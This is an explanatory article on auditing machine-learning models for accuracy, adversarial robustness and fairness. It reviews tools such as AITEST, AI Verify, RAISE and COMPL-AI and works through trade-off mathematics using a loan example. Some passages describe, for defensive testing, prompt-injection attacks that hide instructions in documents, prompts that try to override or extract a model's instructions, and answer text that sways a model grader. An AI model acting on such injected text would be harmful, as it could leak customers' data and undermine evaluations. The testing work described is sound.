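A model accessed through someone else's interface may change without notice. The tool can send it the same few hundred inputs every day and rerun the full audit if the answers change.

### What changes for language models

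The lender might also use a language model to answer applicants' questions and write refusal letters. The audit tool's design would stay the same, but several parts would become harder because the output is free text.

Most questions have no single correct wording, so a grader has to judge each answer. A program can check a fact such as an interest rate by comparing numbers, but grading a letter requires people or a second language model with written marking instructions. Model graders are cheap and fast, but they make mistakes, and an answer may even contain text that influences the grader. The tester should have people mark a sample of the answers and compare their marks with the grader's, separately for each group. For example, 80% of the answers might be correct for both groups, but the grader might wrongly reject 5% of the correct answers to group A and 15% of those to group B, perhaps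 because group B's questions use a dialect. If it never accepts a wrong answer, the measured rates are 76% and 68%, and the 8-point gap comes entirely from the grader. The tool should therefore log the grader's version and instructions, and rerun the tests when either changes.

Leakage is also harder to rule out for language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the internet, where public test questions spread quickly. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even test sets with restricted access can get into training data indirectly. Checking for exact copies is not enough. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reviews research which found that altered copies of test items can raise scores almost as much as clean, relevant training data. Sometimes the answers are in unrelated material. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language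 Models* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to match dates to days of the week. The test rows were not in the training data, but 844 unrelated records there contained the same information.

When the training data is secret, testers can look for signs of memorisation in the model's outputs, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that these signals can be weak for modern models. It is safer to write new test questions after the model's training has ended and keep them private.

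The adversarial module needs a different threat model, because a 2% change to a sentence has no clear meaning. For ordinary users, the allowed changes can be paraphrases, and someone has to check that each one keeps the original meaning. The tool should report both the average result over paraphrases and the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every version. Hostile prompts need a separate test, in which a user tries to make the model ignore its instructions or hides new instructions in a document that the model will read. The attack succeeds if the model does something the lender has forbidden, such as revealing another customer's details. The number of attempts has no natural limit, so a claim of robustness has to specify one.

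Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. This disrupts attacks that rely on consistent decisions near a boundary, and *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers with random outputs. This randomness also complicates matched-pair tests. If the lender changes only the name in a customer's question and the answer changes, the name may not be the cause. The tool has to run each version many times and compare the difference between names with the difference between repeated runs of the same prompt. If the model gives a worse answer to 6% of prompts when the name changes and to 5% when nothing changes, most of the apparent effect is chance variation.

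## Integrated tools already built

IBM, Singapore's government and several research groups have built tools that test accuracy, resistance to attacks and fairness together, at least in some form. Other tools test only one property. For example, *FairLint-DL* (2026) runs inside a code editor and checks for discrimination.

Most public information about the combined tools comes from their documentation and papers by their developers. These sources describe what a tool should do and sometimes give results for an example model, but they rarely show how many faults the tool would miss.

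### Testing a model from the outside

Researchers at IBM in India developed an early combined tool called AITEST. It used metamorphic testing, in which the tester states how a model's answers to two related inputs should compare. For example, a slightly darker photograph should get the same label as the original, and a loan decision should stay the same when only the applicant's sex changes. Testers don't have to supply the correct answers, so the tool can generate many tests from a few real cases.

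*Automated Testing of AI Models* (Haldar, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2021) describes AITEST, a tool that needs only black-box access to a model. The user enters the address of the model's interface, the format of its inputs and outputs, and some seed data, then picks the properties to test and sets thresholds, such as the one for fairness. AITEST counts the passed and failed cases for each property and shows examples of the failures. An earlier version handled tables, text and time series, and the 2021 version added images and speech.

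On handwritten digits, a standard model's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 93.7% when AITEST rotated the images and to 91% when it zoomed in and blurred them. An attack that searched for the most damaging noise cut accuracy to 10%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The paper doesn't give the limit on the noise, so this figure can't be compared with results from other attacks. In the speech tests, AITEST used a voice generator to change the speaker's accent or gender, and one system transcribed "repeat please" in a French accent as "he Peter please".

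A model that refuses every loan passes all metamorphic tests, because its answer never changes. The tests can also mislead when a change to the input alters the correct answer, as when a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. AITEST therefore also measured ordinary accuracy and let users control the strength of each change. IBM included it in a commercial testing platform and used it on industrial models. The researchers planned to add white-box tests and support for video.

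Singapore's AI Verify toolkit also tests models as black boxes, but adds questions about how the organisation developed and manages them. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its data protection commission released a pilot version in 2022. IMDA then set up the non-profit AI Verify Foundation, which develops the toolkit as open-source software.

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Introduction* to version 2.0, users can supply a saved model file, a pipeline that includes the data preparation, or a connection to a model. The data can be tables or images. The foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists technical tests for fairness, explainability (which inputs influence the model's predictions) and robustness. Accuracy has no separate heading and appears mainly as the baseline for the robustness test.

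The toolkit's eight fairness metrics form four pairs, and both metrics in a pair make the same comparison. For instance, one pair compares true positive rates and false negative rates between groups. If the model approves 90% of the creditworthy people in a group, it refuses the other 10%, so the two gaps are always the same size. On the loan model with 1,000 test applications, the four pairs would give gaps of 10, 10, 7.5 and 5 points. None of the eight metrics compares approval rates, so they would not reveal the model's impact ratio of 0.69.

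The toolkit applies corruptions such as blur to images, and runs a version of the Boundary Attack on both images and tables. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox* page, this version starts by adding salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels in a photograph black or white. The developers designed this test for images and warn that its use on tables is "not well-tested". The page describes no rules for keeping altered tabular data, such as a loan application, realistic.

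The test outputs accuracy before and after the attack, the number of altered records, and the number of cases where the attack failed. The user doesn't set a limit on the size of the changes, and the output doesn't include their size, so the result is not robust accuracy under a stated threat model. The results also aren't broken down by group, so the toolkit would not show that the loan model's group B fares much worse under attack.

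When the user uploads a neural network as a file, the toolkit only queries the model, even though it has the parameters needed for stronger, gradient-based attacks. The user also chooses the test data. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* allows "any dataset to be used for Testing", and its instructions don't stop a developer from uploading the training data and getting a flattering result.

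The toolkit is still in use, and the Foundation's website offered it for traditional machine-learning models in November 2026. In 2025 the Foundation added Veritas, a set of tests that helps financial firms see how performance and fairness change with the approval cut-off. Singapore's competition regulator, CCS, has also built on AI Verify to make its own self-assessment tool, which its *Fact Sheet* describes.

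### A completed test is not a passed test

The AI Verify toolkit does not issue a pass or a fail because, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), it "does not define ethical standards". IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* adds that the toolkit does not guarantee that a model is safe or free of bias. The Foundation accredits testing firms for 12 months at a time, but it assesses the firms, not the models they test.

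The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) covers an invented company's model for predicting loan defaults. The summary page lists "3 / 3" tests as successfully run. This means only that the software finished all three tests, though a hurried reader could take it for a perfect score.

The model's accuracy is 50% on the original data, no better than tossing a coin, and 26% after the attack. The model therefore lost nearly half of its correct answers. The report describes this as a 24.08% drop, but that figure is in percentage points. The accompanying text recommends making the model more robust and doesn't mention the 50% accuracy. The chart of influential inputs includes gender and race, which would alarm many lenders, but the standard advice beside it is about whether to share the list with stakeholders.

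AI Verify's sample report tests fairness by comparing men and women on two metrics, and finds gaps of up to 4 percentage points. It recommends no further action if the company considers a gap acceptable. AITEST instead compared each result with a threshold set by the user, who could choose a very lenient one. With both tools, the developer decides what counts as good enough. AI Verify's users can write down their criteria before testing, but the workflow doesn't require it.

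According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* page, users first choose the charts they want in the report, and the toolkit then runs the tests behind those charts. This saves effort, but it also lets a company leave out a test that might make its model look bad. The standard report template reduces this risk because it uses a fixed set of tests and counts any that the user skipped.

The non-technical part has 85 criteria in 11 checklists, one for each principle in Singapore's framework, such as transparency or data governance. The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and a "yes" means it has documents to prove it. In the sample, the company answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. It answered "no" to having a strategy for choosing fairness metrics, which is relevant to the results for the two metrics it chose.

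These answers give an auditor a list of documents to request, but the toolkit can't assess their quality. The list of checks also changes. The AI Verify Foundation updated its *AI Verify Testing Framework* in May 2025 to cover generative AI, and the website version contains 106 checks. Anyone comparing two companies' reports needs to know which list each one used.

### Tools that calculate a score

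*A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models* (Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues, 2023) presents a web application that scores a model's fairness, explainability, robustness and accountability, then combines these into a single trust score. The application uses different robustness measures for different models. For decision trees, it can calculate the smallest change that alters a prediction, or a guaranteed lower bound on that change, which is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack.

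Some of its other choices are odd. The fairness score includes measures of underfitting and overfitting, which are based on accuracy, so a model could gain or lose fairness points for reasons unrelated to any group of people. One robustness measure averages the size of the changes that fooled the model but ignores the cases where the attack failed. If a model withstands every small attack on 99 cases but is fooled by a tiny change on one other, the measure depends only on that one case.

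*RAISE* (Nguyen and Do, 2025) combines 21 metrics into a "Responsibility Score". Eight measure explainability, six fairness, four sustainability (use of energy and computing resources) and three robustness. RAISE converts the metrics to a common scale on which 1 is ideal, calculates a score for each of the four dimensions, and takes their unweighted average. It reports predictive performance separately. The tool needs white-box access because it counts the model's parameters and uses gradients for its adversarial attack.

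Nguyen and Do trained three kinds of neural network on three public datasets. The MLP is a simple network, the ResNet adds shortcuts between layers, and the Transformer is a larger design also used in language models. They trained all three to similar F1 scores, which combine precision and the true positive rate, so that differences on other measures would stand out. The fairness metrics compare results for men and women.

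| Dataset and model | F1 | Explainability | Fairness | Robustness | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, MLP | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| German Credit, ResNet | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| German Credit, Transformer | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Census income, MLP | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Census income, ResNet | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
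| Census income, Transformer | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes readmission, MLP | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Diabetes readmission, ResNet | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Diabetes readmission, Transformer | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

The Transformer ranks first for fairness on German Credit, but it is slightly behind the ResNet on the income data and last on the diabetes data. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes it as excelling in fairness.

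The Transformer's low totals come from its heavy use of computing resources. Without sustainability, its average on German Credit would be 0.77, close to the MLP's 0.79 and well above the ResNet's 0.67. RAISE scales each model's resource use against the highest in the comparison, so adding a larger model would raise the sustainability scores of all the others.

The fairness scores understate disparities between groups. On German Credit, the MLP's false positive rate differs by 33 percentage points between men and women, yet its fairness score is 0.90. One reason is that the score is an average, so good results on other metrics offset the gap. Another is that the published scores match the average of only four of the six metrics, leaving out the approval-rate gap and equalised odds. With all six, the MLP would score 0.86 and fall behind the ResNet, which would stay at 0.90.

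RAISE's robustness score can also contradict its attack results. On German Credit, an attack using the fast gradient sign method lowered the MLP's accuracy by 5 points, the ResNet's by 4 and the Transformer's by 1. The MLP still gets the best robustness score because RAISE averages the attack result with two other measures. On the diabetes data, the attack didn't lower any model's accuracy. The models may be robust, or the attack may be too weak to find their failures, since it takes one step where projected gradient descent takes many.

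Nguyen and Do recommend using the four separate scores rather than the total. Even these scores can hide a large gap, so a developer should look at the individual metrics before choosing a model.

Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing*, display separate results on a dashboard. It covers two case studies, German Credit and a collection of news articles about the war in Ukraine. For German Credit, they trained a program to make small, believable changes to applications that would fool a model. They then measured AUC, on which 50% is chance level, before and after the changes:

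| Model | AUC on real data | AUC under attack | "Robustness" (after ÷ before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.1% | 53.9% | 62.6% |
| Decision tree | 66.0% | 51.0% | 77.3% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 60.3% | 66.6% |
| Support vector machine | 95.5% | 52.9% | 55.3% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 89.2% | 55.7% | 62.5% |

The decision tree performs worst both before and after the attack, but it gets the highest robustness figure because its performance had little room to fall. A model that guessed throughout would score 100%. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio favours weak models but expect developers to have rejected those already. The random forest performs best under attack, so reporting the AUC after the attack would have identified a more useful model.

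The main fairness tests used a decision tree, whose approval rates for applicants under 25 and for older applicants differed by 12.4 percentage points. The dashboard shows fairness and robustness results side by side, but not how the adversarial attack affected each age group.

### Benchmark suites for language models

ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI developed COMPL-AI, a test suite for language models. Its tests come from the requirements of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) collected the legal requirements under each of the Act's six ethical principles and restated them as properties that researchers can measure. They then chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, for those properties.

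Some requirements survived this translation better than others:

| Subject in the Act | What the 2024 version measured |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and capabilities | Answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and programming tasks |
| Robustness | Knowledge questions with spelling mistakes, different dialects or paraphrases, and consistency between answers |
| Resistance to attacks | Prompts that try to override or extract the model's instructions, and 14 scenarios in which it must follow rules |
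| Outputs that people can interpret | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 74 questions to which the model should answer that it is not human |
| Explainability, and whether outcomes are easy to correct | Nothing, for lack of suitable benchmarks |
| Human oversight | Nothing, because the requirement concerns the whole system and not the model |

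The interpretability score therefore measures how well calibrated the model's confidence is, so a model can score well even if a bank employee could not understand why it gave a certain answer. The attack prompts came from fixed, hand-written collections, so the suite did not search for a particular model's weaknesses.

In COMPL-AI, Guldimann and colleagues distinguished stereotypes in a model's text from unequal treatment in tasks that affect people. Almost all of the 12 language models they tested in 2024 did badly on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, and the smaller ones generally scored poorly on robustness and safety. The researchers also criticised the benchmarks, especially the privacy tests, which they found too simple to support a conclusion. They stress that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force.

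Those models and that version of the suite are now old. The code page for *COMPL-AI*, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, describes a second version that was still in progress in March 2026. It runs on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and logs every test question. The page gives the total as 23 benchmarks but lists 27. These include nine for capabilities, five for robustness, two for resistance to attacks, two for unequal treatment and two for stereotypes. The list no longer includes the earlier tests for leaks of personal data and copyrighted text.

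The developers replaced several benchmarks because models had mastered them or might have seen the questions during training. They also changed how some multiple-choice questions are scored. The old version compared the probabilities the model gave each possible answer, whereas the new one has the model write out its answer. A model that gives the highest probability to the right option on 700 of 1,000 questions might get 800 right when it can reason in writing, which would raise its score by 10 percentage points with no change to the model. The developers therefore warn against comparing scores from the two versions, even on the same benchmark.

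Project Moonshot, which the AI Verify Foundation launched in 2024, tests complete applications such as a company's chatbot. The Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts among the risks the tool covers. Moonshot combines standard questions with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. It also follows the Foundation's advice to examine individual failures and report confidence intervals, which help users see whether a small difference might be due to chance. In 2026, the Foundation offered Moonshot for language models and still offered its original toolkit for traditional models.

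Testing the whole application covers steps that testing the model alone misses. A lender's chatbot, for example, may add instructions, search company documents and filter answers, and any of these steps can introduce or prevent a fault. COMPL-AI's 2024 version left such components out, so the lender couldn't have learned much about its own chatbot from a good result for the underlying model.

### Coverage and common gaps

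| Tool | Access | Accuracy | Attacks | Fairness | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITEST (2021) | Black-box | Yes | Search for damaging noise in images | Changed attributes, voices and accents | Passed and failed cases, using the user's thresholds |
| AI Verify 2.0 | Black-box, even with a model file | Baseline for robustness | Boundary Attack | Eight metrics, four distinct gaps | Figures and advice, no pass or fail |
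| Huertas Celdran and colleagues' web tool | White-box for some measures, plus training data | Part of the fairness score | Several, depending on the model | Group comparisons | One trust score |
| RAISE | White-box | Separate F1 score | One-step gradient attack | Six metrics, four of them in the score | Four scores and a total |
| Teixeira and colleagues' dashboard | Models the researchers trained themselves | Yes | Trained generator of altered applications | Group comparisons | Charts for two case studies |
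| COMPL-AI, version 2 | Mostly black-box | Nine capability benchmarks | Fixed attack prompts | Benchmarks for unequal treatment and stereotypes | Benchmark scores and a log |
| Project Moonshot | Black-box | Factual questions | Adversarial prompts and red teaming | Bias in decisions | Benchmark scores with confidence intervals |

All seven tools address accuracy, adversarial robustness and fairness in some way, but none of the outputs described here includes robust accuracy by group. To add it, AI Verify, RAISE and the dashboard would mostly need to break down their attack results by group, since they already run an attack and have each person's group. COMPL-AI would need new test material, because its attack prompts and fairness questions come from different benchmarks.

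The tools for tabular data also lack detailed rules about what an applicant could change. Teixeira and colleagues aimed for changes that a human reviewer would believe, but a believable change may still involve a field that the lender fills in. Zeng and colleagues' experiments on consumer loans showed that a model can look safe or unsafe depending on how an attack handles such rules.

Checks for leaked test data are also limited. Huertas Celdran and colleagues' tool scores the ratio of training to test data, which would still look acceptable if the same people appeared in both. COMPL-AI's developers try to prevent leakage by replacing old benchmarks. An organisation should run its own leakage checks before using any of these tools.

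The published examples also don't show what share of a model's faults the tools catch. AITEST found images that a standard model misread, and RAISE found a large gap between men and women in a credit model, but nobody had a complete list of the faults in those models. To measure the share, researchers have to plant known faults in a model and count how many the tool finds.

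## Mathematical results: why accuracy, robustness and fairness can conflict

Repairing a fault found by an audit tool can make another measure worse, because all three test modules score the same decisions. If the lender moves its approval cut-off or retrains its model, some decisions change, and every measure calculated from them can change too. Some of the resulting conflicts follow from simple arithmetic and are unavoidable for any model, while others depend on the data or on current training methods. Developers can't know in advance which kind they will meet, so they should rerun all three modules after any repair.

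### Fairness against fairness

Suppose a group has $N$ applicants, and a share $p$ of them would repay. The model approves $TPR \times pN$ people who would repay and $FPR \times (1-p)N$ who would default, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If precision is PPV, there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ defaulters for every repayer among the approvals. Therefore:

$$\frac{FPR\,(1-p)}{TPR\;p}=\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot TPR$$

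Chouldechova used this identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS. It also matches the loan model's test results for both groups. In group A, 70% would repay, precision is 87.5% and the true positive rate is 90%, so the identity gives a false positive rate of 2.333 × 0.143 × 0.9, or 30%. In group B, where 50% would repay, it gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%.

Now suppose developers repair the model so that precision and the true positive rate are both 85% in each group. The model then approves 357 of the 420 repayers in group A and 170 of the 200 in group B. For precision to be 85%, it must also approve 63 of the 180 defaulters in A and 30 of the 200 in B, so the false positive rate is 35% in A but only 15% in B.

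The repair closes the equal opportunity gap but widens the gap in false positive rates from 10 to 20 percentage points. It also lowers accuracy in group A from 84% to 79%, below the lender's criterion of 80%. A developer who reran only the failed fairness test would miss both problems.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a tool had the same precision and true positive rate for both groups, its false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. A false positive is someone labelled high-risk who does not reoffend, so the higher rate can mean harsher treatment for Black defendants.

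In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. In terms of the loan example, they required calibration in each group, the same average score $x$ for repayers in both groups, and the same average score $y$ for defaulters in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to the share who repay, so $0.7x + 0.3y = 0.7$ in group A and $0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5$ in group B. The only solution is $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so the model must predict every outcome perfectly.

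The other exception is when both groups repay at the same rate. The two equations are then identical, and even a useless model that gives everyone the same score meets all three conditions. Yes-or-no decisions have one more exception, which is when precision is 100% in both groups. Both false positive rates are then zero, even if the model refuses many people who would repay.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of the two exceptions. How close the data must come depends on how large a gap is tolerated. For example, a model could approve 345 repayers and 34 defaulters in group A, and 174 repayers and 28 defaulters in group B. The groups would then differ by just under 5 percentage points in each of precision, true positive rate and false positive rate, and the model's accuracy would be 83.7%, only slightly better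 than the current model's. The lender can therefore reasonably ask for small gaps on all three measures, but not for exact equality.

### Accuracy against robustness

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's errors under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of cases the model gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error is the share it gets right but an attack can overturn. The loan model has a natural error of 17.6% and a boundary error of 14.0%, so its total error under attack is 31.6% and its robust accuracy is 68.4%. The usual fix is adversarial training, in which a program attacks the model throughout its training and the model is trained to give the right answers for the altered inputs. This reduces boundary error but often increases natural error.

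Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where a very accurate model can't be robust. With 10,000 weak features, it works like this:

1. Toss a coin to label each case +1 or −1.
2. Give the case one strong feature, also +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time.
3. Add the weak features. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label. One of them alone predicts the label 51% of the time, but their combined average does so more than 99.8% of the time.
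4. Let an attacker shift every feature by up to 0.06. The weak features now point just as far in the wrong direction, while the strong feature hardly changes.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. To reach 99% without the attack, it has to use the weak features. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of cases, and the classifier can be wrong in only 1%, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the misleading cases. But a normal case whose weak features have been reversed by the attacker looks exactly like a misleading case with the opposite label. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of the attacked normal cases right, which limits its accuracy under attack to a fifth of 95%, or 19%. (Getting any of the other 5% right under attack would use up part of the same 1% of errors.) In general, if the strong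 feature is right with probability $q$ and the classifier's accuracy is $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most $\delta q/(1-q)$. More training data doesn't raise this limit.

Real data may not look like this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images of different classes. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the two closest training images from different classes differed by 0.212 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Typical attacks change each value by at most 0.031. A classifier that always chose the nearest class would therefore be both accurate and robust on these images.

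Yang and colleagues blamed training methods for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images but only 83.5% of new ones, while an ordinary network correctly classified 93.8% of the new ones. On photographs of house numbers, they reduced the loss of accuracy by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Their argument is weaker for loans, because no classifier can distinguish an applicant who will repay from one who won't if both submit identical forms.

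Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attributed the trade-off to limited data. They found that the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. They also proved that, in a simple linear problem without noise, the trade-off disappears when an ordinary model labels extra data for a robust model to learn from. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adversarial training improved accuracy on small datasets and reduced it on larger ones. The effect of more data seems to depend on the task and the amount of data.

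Another explanation is that the models are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* that if a classifier can take any shape, the most robust decision boundary stays close to the most accurate one. For attacks of size $\varepsilon$, the distance between them is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. This is encouraging for small attacks on smoothly varying data. However, the version of the result for limited data requires the number of examples to grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$, where $d$ is the number of input fields. With ten fields and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is on the order of a million billion examples.

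By contrast, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in its setting, adversarial training causes a fixed loss of accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case where the loss is zero. Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict therefore depends on the data, the model and the size of the attack.

In practice, robust models are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image models from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary models of the same or similar design. Across four sets of tests, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate. Only two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one, but the exact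 matches gave a comparable range of 4 to 14 points.

The tests themselves cause part of the difficulty. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) notes that some attacks on CIFAR-10 produce invalid images, which no longer clearly show the original object. It also estimates that training a model to be as robust as people on this dataset would take an impractical amount of computation. For language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a defence against one type of attack sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to others. Developers who repair a weakness should therefore rerun every attack, including those the model withstood before.

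### Robustness against fairness

Most theory about robustness and fairness compares classes (the correct labels, such as "cat" and "car", or "repay" and "default") rather than groups of people. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised the error rate from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. Attacks fooled the original model on every image, and after adversarial training they still succeeded on 82.7% of cats but only 34.3% of cars.

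Xu and colleagues proved that this can happen when one class is more spread out than the other. Suppose a model gives each applicant a score. Repayers' scores average +2 with a standard deviation of 1, while defaulters' scores average −2 with a standard deviation of 2. With equal numbers of each, the cut-off with the fewest errors is 0.34. At that cut-off, the model wrongly refuses 4.8% of repayers and wrongly approves 12.1% of defaulters.

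If an attacker can move any score by 1 point, every case can move a point towards the other class, so the best cut-off is the one that would suit averages of +1 and −1, which is −0.24. Defaulters were already harder to recognise than repayers, and this cut-off raises the share of them wrongly approved to 18.9% when there is no attack, while wrongly refusing only 1.3% of repayers.

This can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. If both of the lender's groups had these scores, the new cut-off would raise accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4% in group A, where 30% default, and lower it from 91.5% to 89.9% in group B, where half default. The gap would grow from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points, even though the model treats everyone with the same score alike.

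Robustness can also reduce accuracy on rare classes. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 4 strong features and 48 weak ones, where one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other. The best ordinary classifier misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of cases in either class. The best robust classifier ignores the weak features because an attacker could reverse them. This leaves so little evidence that it relies mostly on which class is more common. Even without an attack, it misclassifies half of the rare class but fewer than 0.1% of the common class.

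Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested the effect on groups of people. They trained models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, first in the ordinary way, then with adversarial training, and finally with adversarial training plus a limit on the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. The results for their simpler model, averaged over three runs, were:

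| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average over the two classes) | 76.5% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy under attack | 64.1% | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| Gap in positive predictions, men minus women | 19.0 points | 18.5 points | 9.1 points |
| The same gap under attack | 23.9 points | 19.2 points | 9.2 points |
| Equal opportunity gap, men minus women | 12.2 points | 17.3 points | −3.0 points |

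Adversarial training helped fairness in one respect, because the attack then widened the gap in positive predictions by 0.7 points instead of 4.9. The equal opportunity gap grew, but some of the increase may be chance, since this gap varied by 4 to 5 points between runs. Adding the limit halved the gap in positive predictions and slightly reversed the equal opportunity gap. The reversal was clearer in a small neural network, where the equal opportunity gap went from 8.7 points in men's favour to 8.7 in women's.

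Fairness repairs can also weaken robustness. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) traces this to the distance between cases and the decision boundary. If a lender lowers group B's cut-off to approve more creditworthy people, the newly approved applicants are just above it, and a small change to their forms could get them refused again. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews conflicts in both directions and argues that developers should consider all such properties together. The review deliberately focuses on harmful interactions, so it doesn't show how often a repair improves both.

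### One overall score

If improving one measure can worsen another, it is tempting to combine them and choose the model with the highest total. Suppose the lender is considering a rival model:

| | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Impact ratio | Equal weights | Robustness counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | 0.824 | 0.684 | 0.694 | 0.734 | 0.722 |
| Rival | 0.860 | 0.550 | 0.800 | 0.737 | 0.690 |

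The rival wins narrowly when accuracy, robustness and fairness have equal weights, but loses clearly when robustness counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. It falls behind once the weight on robustness passes 35%, barely more than the equal share of a third.

The scales also affect the result. A model that approved everyone would be 62% accurate, so the lender might rescale accuracy to make 62% count as zero. The order would then change at 43%. The impact ratio has another problem, because a perfect model would score only 0.71 on these applicants. The rival's ratio is higher than that, which raises its total, although a higher ratio here doesn't mean better decisions.

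A single score is still useful because developers can use it to sort hundreds of candidate models and managers can track it over time. Anyone comparing three separate numbers also has to weigh them somehow, and publishing the weights at least lets others challenge the choice. But, as with RAISE, a total can hide a serious weakness. Bunzel therefore plots each model by both accuracy and robustness instead of combining them into one score.

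One alternative to an average is a separate minimum for each measure. With minimums of 0.80 for accuracy, 0.65 for robust accuracy and 0.80 for the impact ratio, the loan model fails on the impact ratio and the rival fails on robust accuracy. An average would still have ranked one of them first. A drawback of minimums is that a model with robust accuracy of 0.649 fails and one with 0.651 passes, although the difference may be due to chance. The organisation also has to decide who sets the minimums.

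Another option is to list every model for which no rival is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Both models above would be on the list. A third with scores of 0.82, 0.54 and 0.69 would not, because the loan model beats it on all three. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study such a list for fairness and accuracy, and calculate how far a developer with limited data can end up from the true best options.

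The list excludes clearly inferior models without requiring weights for the measures, but it gets longer as the number of measures grows, and someone still has to choose from it. The lender could first remove models that miss a minimum and then compare those left on the list. The measures should include robust accuracy for each group. A short list also doesn't prove that nothing better exists. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that many methods search only some of the possible decision rules, so they can't determine whether a less discriminatory alternative is available.

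## Mathematical results: what a limited number of queries can establish

The lender's results come from 1,000 past applicants, and another 1,000 would have given slightly different results. An auditor therefore has to work out how far a measured rate could be from the true rate among all applicants. That depends on how many cases the auditor tests, how the auditor chooses them, and whether the auditee answers honestly.

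### Random samples

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a random sample is badly misleading. If the true rate is $p$ and a sample of $n$ cases gives $\hat p$, then:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

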